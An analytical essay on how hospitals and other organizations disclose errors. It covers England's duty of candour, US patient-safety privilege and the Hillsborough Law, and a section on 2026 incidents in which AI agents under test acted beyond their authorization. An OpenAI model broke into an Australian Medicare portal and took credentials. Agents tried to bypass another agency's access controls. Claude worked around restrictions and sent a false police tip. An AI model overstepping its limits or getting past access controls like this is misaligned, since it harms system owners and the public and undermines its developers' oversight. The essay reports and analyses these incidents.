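In December 2023 the government announced a review of the duty in DHSC's *Review of the duty of candour in health and care settings*, acknowledging that providers had applied it unevenly. The department then asked the public for evidence and received 261 responses. DHSC's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) reports that only 23% of respondents said providers comply correctly when a notifiable incident occurs.

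| Share who agreed that | Health or care professionals | Patients or service users | Family members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers comply correctly with the duty | 39% | 4% | 0% |
| Providers engage with those affected in a meaningful and compassionate way | 38% | 4% | 3% |
| Providers categorize and record incidents correctly | 31% | 3% | 7% |
| Staff know and understand the requirements | 25% | 17% | 17% |
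| The harm thresholds are clear or well understood | 25% | 10% | 11% |

These percentages don't measure how often hospitals comply. People chose whether to respond, and those with a grievance had more reason to. Only 48 patients and 31 family members responded, while the NHS has about 600 million patient contacts a year. The department also suspected that many respondents had confused the organization's duty with the professional one.

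The professionals' answers are harder to dismiss, because they had less reason than bereaved families to think badly of hospitals. Only 39% said that providers comply correctly with the duty, and only a quarter said that its thresholds are clear. Some described incidents in which staff had misclassified the harm, or had apologized in person but never in writing. If the people who have to apply the duty don't understand when it applies, some failures that look like concealment to a family may be confusion, and the family would have no way to tell the difference.

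### How a duty becomes a form letter

Respondents complained that hospitals treated the duty as a box to tick and sent impersonal letters based on standard templates. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a hospital with hundreds of incidents and too few staff will tend to put its effort into what an inspector can easily check. An inspector can confirm that a letter went out promptly and contains an apology. Checking whether the account is complete takes far longer, and an inspector can hardly check whether the apology was sincere.

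Staff may also be afraid to write the letter. One professional told the department that some colleagues felt they were "declaring their own guilt" by completing the paperwork, even after managers had told them otherwise, and passed it from one person to another until the deadline had gone by. A template helps because a nurse can fill in a name and a date without deciding how to describe a mistake. It also gives the hospital something to show the regulator if it needs to prove due diligence.

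The patient with the overdose might then receive a letter in which the hospital apologizes for "an incident relating to your medication" and says it is looking into it. The letter would appear to comply, but the patient would not learn that the dose was ten times too high or that a computer had suggested it. If the hospital already knew those facts, the letter would breach Regulation 20, because the account must include everything the hospital knows about the incident. The regulator would have to compare the letter with the hospital's records to detect the breach.

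One relative wrote that, eight months after their father's death, they still didn't know the sequence of events that night or who had been looking after him. A warmer letter would not have helped much with that, and training staff to sound compassionate will do little unless the hospital also gives them the facts to pass on.

In March 2025 the government had still not given a final response to the review. Health minister Ashley Dalton told Parliament that the government supported the review and saw the duty as a way to promote openness and learning (Dalton, 2025, *Duty of Candour Review*).

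### Are more open hospitals safer?

Supporters of openness often cite a 2019 study in Health Affairs by Veronica Toffolutti and David Stuckler. They compared 137 English NHS hospital trusts between 2012 and 2014, using staff surveys to score how open each one was. A one-point increase in the standardized openness score was associated with a hospital mortality rate about 6.5% lower. If openness were the cause, a one-point increase would mean about 65 fewer deaths a year at a trust that has 1,000.

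Staff openness may not itself reduce deaths. A trust with good managers and enough nurses would probably have both more open staff and fewer deaths, even if the openness saved no one. Staff may also be more open where less goes wrong because they have less to hide. Edmondson's study of hospital units suggests how openness might help, but it did not measure deaths.

The result also provides little evidence about the duty of candour, because the data come almost entirely from before November 2014 and the staff surveys reflect what it was like to work at a trust, not what the trust told its patients. A hospital could encourage its staff to report every error and still send families a form letter. To test the duty, researchers would need to measure what patients were told before and after 2014, and preferably compare the results with those from hospitals that the law did not cover. The law did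 not cover private hospitals in England for a few months, but that is a short time in which to look for a change in deaths.

### Pennsylvania's seven-day letter

Pennsylvania made disclosure compulsory 12 years before England did. Under a 2002 law, the Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error Act, a hospital must tell the patient in writing about a "serious event" within seven days of the event or its discovery. A serious event is one that causes death or an unanticipated injury that needs additional care. Under the law, the notice is not an admission of liability. Hospitals also report serious events and near misses to the state, but they don't have to tell patients about near misses.

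Pennsylvania's rule is easier to check than England's, because anyone with the two dates can see whether the hospital was late. England's "as soon as reasonably practicable" leaves room for argument, as the Plymouth trust's slow apology showed. But Pennsylvania's law requires less, with no conversation, apology or second letter giving the results of the investigation. After seven days, the hospital in the overdose example might know that the dose was wrong but not why the assistant had proposed it. The hospital could meet its legal duty to the patient by sending a short, accurate letter before it had the most useful information.

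There is little evidence on whether this law, or similar ones in other American states, changed what hospitals tell patients. In 2010, Anna Mastroianni and colleagues analyzed the wording of states' apology and disclosure laws, but not hospitals' behavior. They concluded that most of the laws had serious shortcomings, which might even discourage full disclosure. To measure behavior, someone would have to read a sample of patients' charts, identify the serious events, and check whether each patient had received a notice. Counting only the notices would be as misleading as counting incident reports.

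### Does the threat of punishment make hospitals more guarded?

The best argument for a mandate is that some patients don't know anything went wrong. They can't ask for an explanation, complain or hire a lawyer, so under a voluntary system they depend on the hospital choosing to tell them. Michigan's hospitals chose to, but for years most other hospitals did not follow. A doctor who wants to be honest can also cite a legal duty when a manager would prefer silence. One relative told DHSC that hospital leaders were wrongly warning staff that disclosure meant admitting liability, and on that point the law at least clearly supports the staff.

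Critics reply that people who fear punishment write carefully and say little. They also expect hospitals to put effort into arguing that an injury was "expected" or fell just short of moderate harm, rather than into explaining it. The responses to DHSC describe both behaviors, so the critics are right that England's duty has not prevented them.

They are less convincing about the cause. Fear of the duty's own penalties can't explain much of the defensiveness, because a large NHS trust has little to fear from a £1,600 fine and most trusts have never faced one. When staff told DHSC what they were afraid of, they mentioned blame, litigation and a lack of support from managers, all of which existed long before 2014. Larger penalties might make trusts take disclosure seriously or might lead them to run every letter past a lawyer first.

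More frequent checks seem more likely to work than larger fines. The Cornwall review found breaches by reading the trust's existing files, and any regulator with enough staff could do the same elsewhere each year. In the call for evidence, 52% of respondents thought CQC's regulation and enforcement had been inadequate, and several said they had never heard of any enforcement.

### The Hillsborough Law

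Parliament has been considering a broader duty with heavier sanctions. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would require public officials to tell the truth about disasters even when it harms their reputation. Its nickname refers to a crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield in April 1989 that killed 97 Liverpool football fans. An independent inquiry found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans.

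The bill creates a "duty of candour and assistance" for public authorities and officials when they deal with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, according to Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough Law legislation passed in House of Commons* (2026). It requires public bodies to adopt codes of conduct, and makes it a crime to breach the duty or mislead the public. As introduced in 2025, the bill set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for these offenses.

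For hospitals, the new duty would apply alongside Regulation 20. Regulation 20 requires the hospital to tell the patient what happened, and the only realistic penalty is a small fine on the organization. The new duty would require the hospital to be candid with a coroner or a public inquiry, and individual officials could face prosecution. It is meant to bring out documents like the internal report that the Mid Staffordshire trust kept from the coroner. It would do much less for a patient who survives an overdose and goes home, because most injuries never lead to an inquest or an inquiry.

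Prosecuting individuals also brings back the fear of punishment that blameless review tries to remove. A nurse who made an honest mistake should have nothing to fear from a law against lying about it, but she may not feel sure of that when an investigator asks why she skipped a check, and she might reasonably want a lawyer before answering. It would help if the early prosecutions under the new offenses were of senior people who hid documents rather than junior staff who gave confused accounts.

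The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on July 14, 2026, after a delay over whether it should cover the intelligence services. It will cover them, with a "secure process" for information that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press report *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026). The bill then went to the House of Lords (Civil Service World, 2026, *Duty of candour*), which Lawless expected to approve it within weeks. Approval seems to have taken longer. On October 29, the PoliticsHome opinion article *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) still called it a bill and argued that it needed closer examination.

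## OpenAI's late notice and apology to Australia in 2026

In 2026 several Australian government agencies were like a patient who learns of a medical error only if the hospital admits it. In June an experimental OpenAI model got into a non-public part of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August but didn't tell the agency responsible until September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

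### From the breach to the apology

During training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding them and entered the Medicare portal's internal systems without OpenAI's authorization. According to the company's statement, the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient's records (quoted at length in Gibson, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026).

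OpenAI found the breach while checking old training runs, a search it began after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. The dates below are Australian, so some are a day later than in American accounts.

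| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The model enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check |
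| September 15 | The agency confirms that its portal has a security weakness |
| September 19 | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials |
| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York for the UN General Assembly, makes the breach public |
| September 29 | OpenAI publishes its apology |
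| October 6 | Kwon answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

The government was responsible for some of the delay. Its staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email and about another week to tell the prime minister's office. But OpenAI made delay more likely by writing to an inbox for tips from strangers and calling the matter a "security vulnerability". On September 14 the agency's head of information security was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". OpenAI did explain in the email that its model had read internal files, but a busy official could still have taken the message for a routine bug report rather than a notice from the company whose model had broken in.

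Kwon told the hearing that staff "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. This is a good "second story", as safety researchers use the term. Security specialists often report weaknesses to inboxes like this one, so the choice probably seemed normal to the people who made it. Kwon conceded that OpenAI should have gone directly to government officials.

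### How OpenAI explained the delay

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) opens by admitting that the company's models had accessed government websites without authorization and that it should have handled its response better. In Robbennolt's terms this is a full apology, because it accepts responsibility.

OpenAI said it had delayed notifying the Australian government because it wanted to investigate and give a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It now thought it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and sent updates as it learned more. Kwon told the hearing that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

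There is a reasonable case for waiting, because early explanations are as risky here as in a hospital. An agency that receives an alarming but mistaken report might close a useful service needlessly.

But after waiting four weeks, OpenAI still did not give a full account. In the September 10 email, the company wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In the apology 19 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this in between, and "no evidence" is weaker than a denial. Still, whether credentials were taken is among the first things an agency needs to know after a break-in, because it may have to replace them before someone else uses them.

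OpenAI could have sent a more useful message in mid-August, in two sentences, saying that its model had got into the portal and that it didn't yet know what the model had taken. Services Australia could then have closed the portal and moved the data about a month sooner than it did. The agency could also have helped with the investigation, because it knew its own systems and OpenAI had the record of what its model did. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until the briefing on September 22.

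### Compared with a good medical disclosure

Under England's duty of candour, the conversation and the apology come before the results of the investigation. OpenAI nearly reversed this order. It investigated, then sent an email, then briefed officials, and apologized only after the prime minister had complained in public. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, so it was not entirely responsible for the 12 days before officials got one.

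OpenAI's eventual account was much better than a form letter. OpenAI listed what its models had retrieved from each agency and explained what the Medicare model had been trying to find. As a new precaution, its research models now work from stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI also said its current monitoring would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted staff to review it urgently. Most of the patients Moore and colleagues interviewed were never told this much about prevention.

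Some of the promises are also firmer than those in the 2025 postmortems, which set no deadlines. At the hearing, Kwon promised immediate notice of breaches, regular updates and more monitoring during training, according to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It promised a taskforce of outside local experts, whose proposals for better reporting rules and for securing government systems are due before the end of 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

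OpenAI's offer to make amends is less like a hospital's, which goes to a particular patient for a particular injury. OpenAI offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defense. The credits may help them protect their systems, but they don't compensate Services Australia for what it spent investigating the breach and moving its data.

Disclosure to the public is harder to compare with medicine, because a hospital can, and usually should, tell only the patient, while a government website belongs to the public. OpenAI published nothing about the Medicare breach until Albanese did. However, announcing a security weakness before the agency has dealt with it can help attackers, and the tabled messages show that government staff were worried OpenAI would go public before they were ready. OpenAI's silence between September 10 and September 24 is therefore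 much easier to defend than its silence in the four weeks before.

### The incident below the threshold

OpenAI's apology covered four sites, including Medicare's portal. Agents had also retrieved system settings and logs from the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, and survey totals from the Victorian health department. The fourth site was that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. OpenAI told the Victorian department on September 10, the crime bureau on September 18 and the institute on September 24, after the Medicare breach had become public.

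OpenAI notified the institute last because it had decided that the activity there did not meet its criterion for disclosure. The company said the activity "seemed consistent with public access". The statistics the agents downloaded do appear to have been public, but the agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls.

The failed attempt was a near miss, and OpenAI seems to have judged it mainly by what the agents obtained rather than by what they tried to do. England's duty of candour also leaves out near misses. A patient can do little with the news of a near miss, but the institute could have checked whether its controls had held everywhere and whether other agents had tried to get past them.

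The attempt was also connected to the serious breach. According to Information Age's timeline, the agent tried the institute first and turned to the Medicare portal when that failed. An agency's own records would show only some blocked requests, and only OpenAI could see that they were the first step in a break-in elsewhere.

OpenAI needs some threshold for urgent warnings, because recipients would soon stop reading them if it sent one about every blocked request. It told Australian lawmakers that it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it is still searching around 50 petabytes of data (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). It could instead send each organization a periodic list of failed attempts and keep urgent notices for successful ones. OpenAI currently judges for itself whether an incident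 meets its criterion, much as English hospitals do.

### What the hearing added

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the committee on October 6 and sent Kwon instead. OpenAI and Anthropic had already turned down a Senate hearing planned for October 1, citing short notice, and the Senate canceled it. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh appeared before the same committee two weeks later, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied any.

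Walsh had a point, since one member of parliament gave Kwon a minute to sell Australians on the benefits of AI. But the questioning did produce the explanation for the misdirected email and Kwon's agreement that the breach might not have been discovered without it. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data from at least five Australian government websites, one more than it had named the week before.

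Written records were more useful for checking what each side had told the public. ABC News obtained the September 10 email, which differs from the apology on the matter of credentials. The tabled messages showed that the government had itself delayed for nine days, which Albanese had reason not to emphasize when he criticized OpenAI for taking "way too long". Those messages did not become public until late November.

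Albanese also said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI had reported a breach that Australia's security agencies had missed, and a company in its position might conclude, as some Dutch air traffic controllers seem to have done after the Schiphol prosecution, that it would have been safer to say nothing. But much of the anger in Australia was about the delay, and a company that had called the right official in August would have faced less of it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents, which the government is considering.

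### Three clocks

Albanese complained that the government heard about the breach almost three months after it happened. That period combines the time the developer took to detect the breach with the time it then took to tell those affected, and these two delays have different causes. A third delay runs from that notice until the public finds out.

| Incident | Occurrence to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
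|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | About 8 weeks | About 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Victorian health department | About 2 months | About 4 weeks | 19 days |
| New South Wales crime bureau | About 2 months | About 5 weeks | 11 days |
| Institute of Health and Welfare | About 2 months | About 6 weeks | 5 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Within a two-month total | Within the same total | Anthropic published on October 9 |

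The third clock stops for Medicare at Albanese's announcement and for the other Australian agencies at OpenAI's apology, when the company first named all four.

OpenAI took longer to discover the breach than it then took to tell Services Australia. If the law had required OpenAI to notify the agency within a day of discovering the breach, the wait would have fallen from about 12 weeks to about eight. To shorten it further, OpenAI would have had to discover the breach sooner, so its claim about its new monitoring matters at least as much as Kwon's promise of immediate notice. Outsiders can check the promise the next time OpenAI reports a breach, by comparing the date it found the problem with the date it told anyone, but they can't easily check the monitoring because they don't hear about the breaches it misses.

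A deadline that starts at detection also gives developers an incentive not to look for incidents. OpenAI deserves some credit for going back through old runs, a search that was costing it more than $500,000 a day by the time of the hearing.

Anthropic's case shows why it is worth measuring the delays separately. At the October 6 hearing, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said Anthropic had found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet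 access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these cases, in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two months cover both of the first two clocks, detection and notification, so the total alone doesn't show whether Anthropic met Orr's standard. Anthropic may have taken nearly all of that time to discover the tip and then told the police within days. If it discovered the tip early and waited, the police have a much stronger complaint about its candor.

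The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. It was a near miss, like the failed attempt involving the Australian institute, but the police still wanted to know about it. A false murder tip could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and police who know an AI model sent one can look for others.

Google was also late to disclose that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests, which The Indian Express reported in September 2026. How much the delay matters depends on when the three companies found out. If Google warned them promptly and delayed public disclosure while they made repairs, the delay may have protected them. If they found out only when the public did, they lost time they could have used to check their systems. The same distinction applies to Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its models had entered companies' systems.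 Anthropic did not name the companies in that disclosure, but it may have told each of them everything.

### The Tumbler Ridge apology

OpenAI has also apologized over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account before the attack but had not told the police. As in Australia, OpenAI failed to pass on information that outsiders needed. But the Tumbler Ridge case involved a product in public use instead of a model under test, and OpenAI faced a different decision.

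When OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach in August, the breach had already happened, and the company's own model had caused it. OpenAI knew which agency to tell and could have done so without exposing any user's private conversations. Reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have required OpenAI to predict what a person might do and give the police information about a customer who might never have hurt anyone.

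Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for alarming conversations about violence, and one of the users is planning an attack. If it reports them all, the police get one report about a real threat and 999 about people who were writing fiction, venting or in distress. Some of those people may get a frightening visit from armed officers. If the company reports only the ten accounts that look worst, it may leave out the user planning the attack. Faster notice doesn't solve this problem, because the company first has to decide whom to report.

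The closest comparison in medicine is therefore a therapist whose patient may be dangerous. Therapists normally keep what patients tell them confidential, but in the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that they must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. A therapist has usually met the patient, and in Tarasoff the patient had a particular victim in mind. An AI company may have only a set of conversations and no idea who is at risk.

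A blameless review of the decision would also have to set aside the outcome. Concluding that OpenAI's staff were careless because the user they banned later attacked people would repeat the Dallas hospital's mistake. Reviewers should ask what the staff could see in the account at the time, what rule they applied, and whether that rule would also have missed other dangerous users. British Columbia's Apology Act, which also protects companies' admissions of fault, should make it easier for OpenAI to answer the town's questions.

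The two failures also differed in whether a late warning could still help. Services Australia lost about a month in which it could have secured its portal, but it could still secure it in September. A warning about the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have been useful only before the shooting.

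## Legal secrecy for hospital safety reports in the United States

Australians learned much of what they know about OpenAI's late notice from internal government messages. American patients often can't get similar documents about an injury, because state and federal laws keep many hospital safety reports out of court. Legislators hoped this secrecy would bring in more reports and make care safer. American hospitals got better at noticing the harm they caused between 2008 and 2018, but little evidence links this to secrecy, and patients suffered harm almost as often at the end of the period as at the start.

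### Peer review in the states

In peer review, doctors judge a colleague's care and may recommend training, supervision or limits on what the colleague can do. This can be hard, because they may have to tell a friend that a mistake killed someone. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to give a malpractice plaintiff the minutes of these reviews. It reasoned that doctors would stop criticizing one another honestly if their words could be used in a lawsuit. States adopted similar protections in their own laws, which often cover morbidity and mortality (M&M) conferences too.

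The state laws varied a good deal. *Practical Considerations Arising from the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act* (Mitchell, 2023) describes inconsistency over whether plaintiffs could demand peer review documents or use them at trial. A privilege tied to one hospital's committee also did little to help a hospital that wanted to warn others. If the hospital in the overdose example sent its findings to another state, a court there might treat them as ordinary evidence, so the hospital's lawyers would have had good reason not to share them.

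### What the federal law added

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 with almost no opposition. The law lets hospitals send safety reports to outside patient safety organizations (PSOs), which analyze the reports and advise the hospitals. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), by the Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), explains the system. Participation is voluntary, and PSOs receive no federal money for this work. Neither insurers nor regulators can run a PSO, so the people reading a report have no power to punish the hospital that sent it. NASA similarly receives safety reports from American pilots and has no power to punish them.

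There were 108 patient safety organizations (PSOs) in 2023. Among the 44 that told the government they worked with hospitals, the median served 47 hospitals and the largest served 946. A PSO that large could notice if the same AI assistant had proposed ten times the correct dose in several cities, even if each hospital had seen only one case.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects "patient safety work product". This is information that a hospital collects or creates to report to a patient safety organization (PSO), does report, and could use to improve care. The Act makes it privileged and confidential, with a few exceptions. A hospital or PSO that discloses it without permission can be fined.

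### Following one report

Suppose the 100 mg dose reached the patient in an American hospital that works with a PSO. The nurse fills in an incident form. The hospital's safety office then carries out a root cause analysis, a structured investigation of why the error happened, and sends the form and the analysis to the PSO. The PSO compares them with reports from other hospitals and replies with advice. If the patient sues, the patient's lawyer is more likely to get some of this information than the rest.

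| Information | Can the patient's lawyer get it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The chart, including the order for 100 mg | Yes | The Act excludes medical records |
| The log showing that the AI assistant proposed 100 mg | Probably | The hospital or developer keeps the log to run the software, whether or not anyone reports an error |
| The nurse's incident form | It depends on the state | Courts may refuse to protect a form that state law requires |
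| The root cause analysis | Usually not | The hospital made it for the PSO, though Florida patients may have a right to it |
| The PSO's advice | Usually not | It is part of the protected work |
| What the nurse remembers | Yes, by questioning the nurse under oath | Reporting a fact to a PSO doesn't make the fact itself secret |

So the lawyer can prove the overdose, but if the investigators learned from interviews that a manager had turned down a request for a second check, the root cause analysis may be the only record of it.

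Some outsiders can see the protected material. Under the U.S. Code, the hospital can give the material to the police if it reasonably believes they need it to enforce the criminal law, so a nurse in RaDonda Vaught's position couldn't count on it staying secret. Researchers on HHS-approved projects can use it, within the usual limits on health data. The PSO may also send reports to a federal contractor, which removes identifying details before the data enter a national database, so HHS doesn't see the identifiable version.

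A hospital may also share material that does not assess or describe the actions of an identifiable provider. It could therefore warn the assistant's developer that the software misreads decimals, without revealing who approved the order. This exception matters for AI errors because a patient safety organization can advise hospitals to check doses more carefully, but only the developer can repair the model.

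Patients have no right to see the protected analysis. The hospital can always explain the facts in the chart, and it can share the analysis if every provider it identifies agrees, but a doctor who expects a lawsuit has reason to refuse. This makes the system awkward to combine with a communication-and-resolution program, which promises patients the findings. Of the five patient safety organizations that HHS inspectors interviewed, only one had built CANDOR, the federal version of such a program, into its work.

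The Act also forbids a hospital to punish an employee for reporting in good faith, but it doesn't stop the hospital from disciplining someone for the error itself.

### Kentucky and the reports that states require

Luvetta Goff died of complications from elective surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. Her estate sued the surgeons and asked for an incident report that a nurse had entered in the hospital's safety system. The surgeons replied that the federal Act made the report privileged, according to Justia's summary of *Tibbs v. Circuit Court*, better known as *Tibbs v. Bunnell*.

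Kentucky's Court of Appeals decided that the Act protected only documents in which the hospital examined its own conduct. It told the trial judge to read the report privately to see whether it contained any such analysis. In *Tibbs*, the Kentucky Supreme Court (2014) rejected that test but still would not protect everything in the report. Kentucky already required hospitals to keep incident reports, and the court did not think a hospital could make a required record secret by collecting it in a system meant for a PSO.

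Only three of the six participating justices fully supported the main opinion in that decision, as the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016) later pointed out. One agreed only with the result, and two dissented. But the court has kept to the same distinction. In December 2025 it ruled in a case brought by a woman who had fallen during a hospital stay. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* describes the ruling as distinguishing routine regulatory reports from privileged safety work. An incident report that the state requires is open to the plaintiff even if the hospital also sends a copy to its PSO. State peer review law doesn't protect it either, if it is a factual report that merely prompts a later investigation. But a root cause analysis made for the PSO is fully protected, including its factual parts,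 according to the legal database Casemine.

Kentucky's rule is a sensible compromise, because it gives the patient an early record of what happened and leaves staff free to discuss why. Its weakness is that it also protects facts recorded in the analysis. A hospital could keep its incident forms short and put awkward discoveries in the later analysis. The patient's lawyer could still question witnesses under oath about those discoveries, but would have to guess that they exist.

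State courts disagree about which documents count as work product under the federal Act, and Florida's interpretation was much less favorable to hospitals than Kentucky's. Protection therefore still varies by state, although Mitchell writes that the Act resolved the inconsistency among state laws by overriding them.

### Florida's Amendment 7

In November 2004, Florida voters added a right to the state constitution that largely undoes peer review privilege. Amendment 7 lets patients see a hospital's or doctor's records of "adverse medical incidents". The definition includes near misses, which could have caused injury but didn't, and incidents that a peer review committee has examined.

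When PSOs began work in 2008, Florida's hospitals gained an argument against the amendment, because federal law normally overrides a state constitution. Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville made that argument when a family suing it asked for incident records. A trial judge ordered the hospital to hand over the documents, but a state appeals court sided with the hospital in 2015. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (Pariente, 2017).

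The court held that Congress had set up a voluntary system and never intended it to protect hospitals from Amendment 7. Justia's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017) says that a hospital's "unilateral decision of where to place the documents" can't protect records that state law leaves open. Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected* explains that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the hospital's appeal in October 2017, so the ruling still limits the federal protection in Florida.

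Amendment 7 looks like a natural experiment because it changed the law for hospitals in Florida but not for comparable hospitals in other states. If staff keep quiet because patients might read their reports, reporting in Florida should have fallen after 2004 compared with a state such as Georgia. Reports might also have become vaguer, and doctors might have avoided serving on review committees. Parks, writing for the American Medical Association, warned that the *Charles* decision could stifle the sharing of incident reports.

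That was a forecast, and there is little evidence on what followed. Even good data from Florida would be hard to interpret. Patients had the legal right from 2004, but they and hospitals fought over its scope in court for years. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that it covered records from before the vote, and the dispute over PSOs lasted until 2017. A study that compared 2003 with 2006 might find no effect simply because hospitals weren't yet handing over many records.

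On the same day in 2004, Florida's voters also approved Amendment 8, which bars doctors from practicing in the state after three findings of malpractice. A doctor with two findings would have a strong reason to avoid creating a record of another error, even if no patient could read it. If reports did fall, researchers would struggle to tell which amendment was responsible.

A better study would sample patients' charts in Florida and several other states, have independent reviewers identify the harm, and check how much of it each hospital had recorded. Using independent reviewers would avoid the problem Edmondson found with counts of drug errors. Comparing the years before and after 2017 would avoid the confusion with Amendment 8.

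Amendment 7 clearly improved patients' access to information, but only for patients who know to ask, so it does not replace a duty to disclose like England's.

### How much harm hospitals notice

Federal inspectors have twice done this kind of chart review nationwide. They had clinicians read the records of a sample of Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, and identify any harm from care. They then asked each hospital whether its incident reports or other safety systems had picked up the harm.

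Among patients sampled in 2008, 27% had suffered harm, and the hospitals had missed 86% of the harmful events. In a second sample, of patients who left hospital in October 2018, 25% had suffered harm and hospitals had missed 49% of the events, according to Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The inspectors judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm in the second sample.

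PSOs started work between the two samples, but hospitals in the second sample found most of the captured events without staff coming forward. Record reviews accounted for 54% of those events and real-time monitoring for 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. A reviewer can find an infection in a chart whether or not the nurse feels safe reporting it, so the comparison between samples is weak evidence that secrecy makes staff speak up. Privilege might still make a hospital more willing to look for events, because the hospital can keep its analysis from a plaintiff.

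Fear doesn't seem to explain most of the harm events that hospitals missed. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that in many cases, staff told inspectors they hadn't considered the event to be harm or that it wasn't standard practice to record it. Hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm. A nurse who thinks a bad reaction to a drug is a normal part of treatment won't report it just because the report would be confidential.

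Hospitals also left out events they were required to report. Of 94 harmful events that hospitals had recorded, 15 fell under a federal or state reporting requirement, and the hospitals had reported five of those. States received reports of only one of the eight events they required hospitals to report. Two of the other seven had contributed to a patient's death. In one of these two cases, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery, and the hospital's staff couldn't tell inspectors whether anyone had reported it.

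The inspectors, who are the federal government's own auditors, could not say how many of the 94 events hospitals had reported to PSOs, because the Act protects that information.

### Have the secret reports been useful?

Most hospitals that use a PSO seem to like it. According to HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), over half of the country's acute care hospitals were using one, and almost all of these users found it valuable. Like the surveys in which doctors praised their redesigned M&M conferences, this is evidence of participants' opinions. Some studies of individual PSOs also report improvements at member hospitals.

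Secrecy makes the quality of the analysis harder to judge from outside. Inspectors found that of 48 captured events that Fierce Healthcare describes, hospitals had investigated only 17, and 11 had led to changes. When a hospital records an event but never investigates it, the number of reports rises, but the hospital doesn't learn why the harm happened.

Sharing between hospitals was a main purpose of the Act, but the results have been poor. PSOs can send reports to a national database, but only three of the 44 that said they worked with hospitals did so in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told inspectors that it collects 500,000 a year. PSOs also record events in different ways, and in 2019 HHS OIG reported that 42% of them couldn't contribute to the database because they didn't use the government's standard forms.

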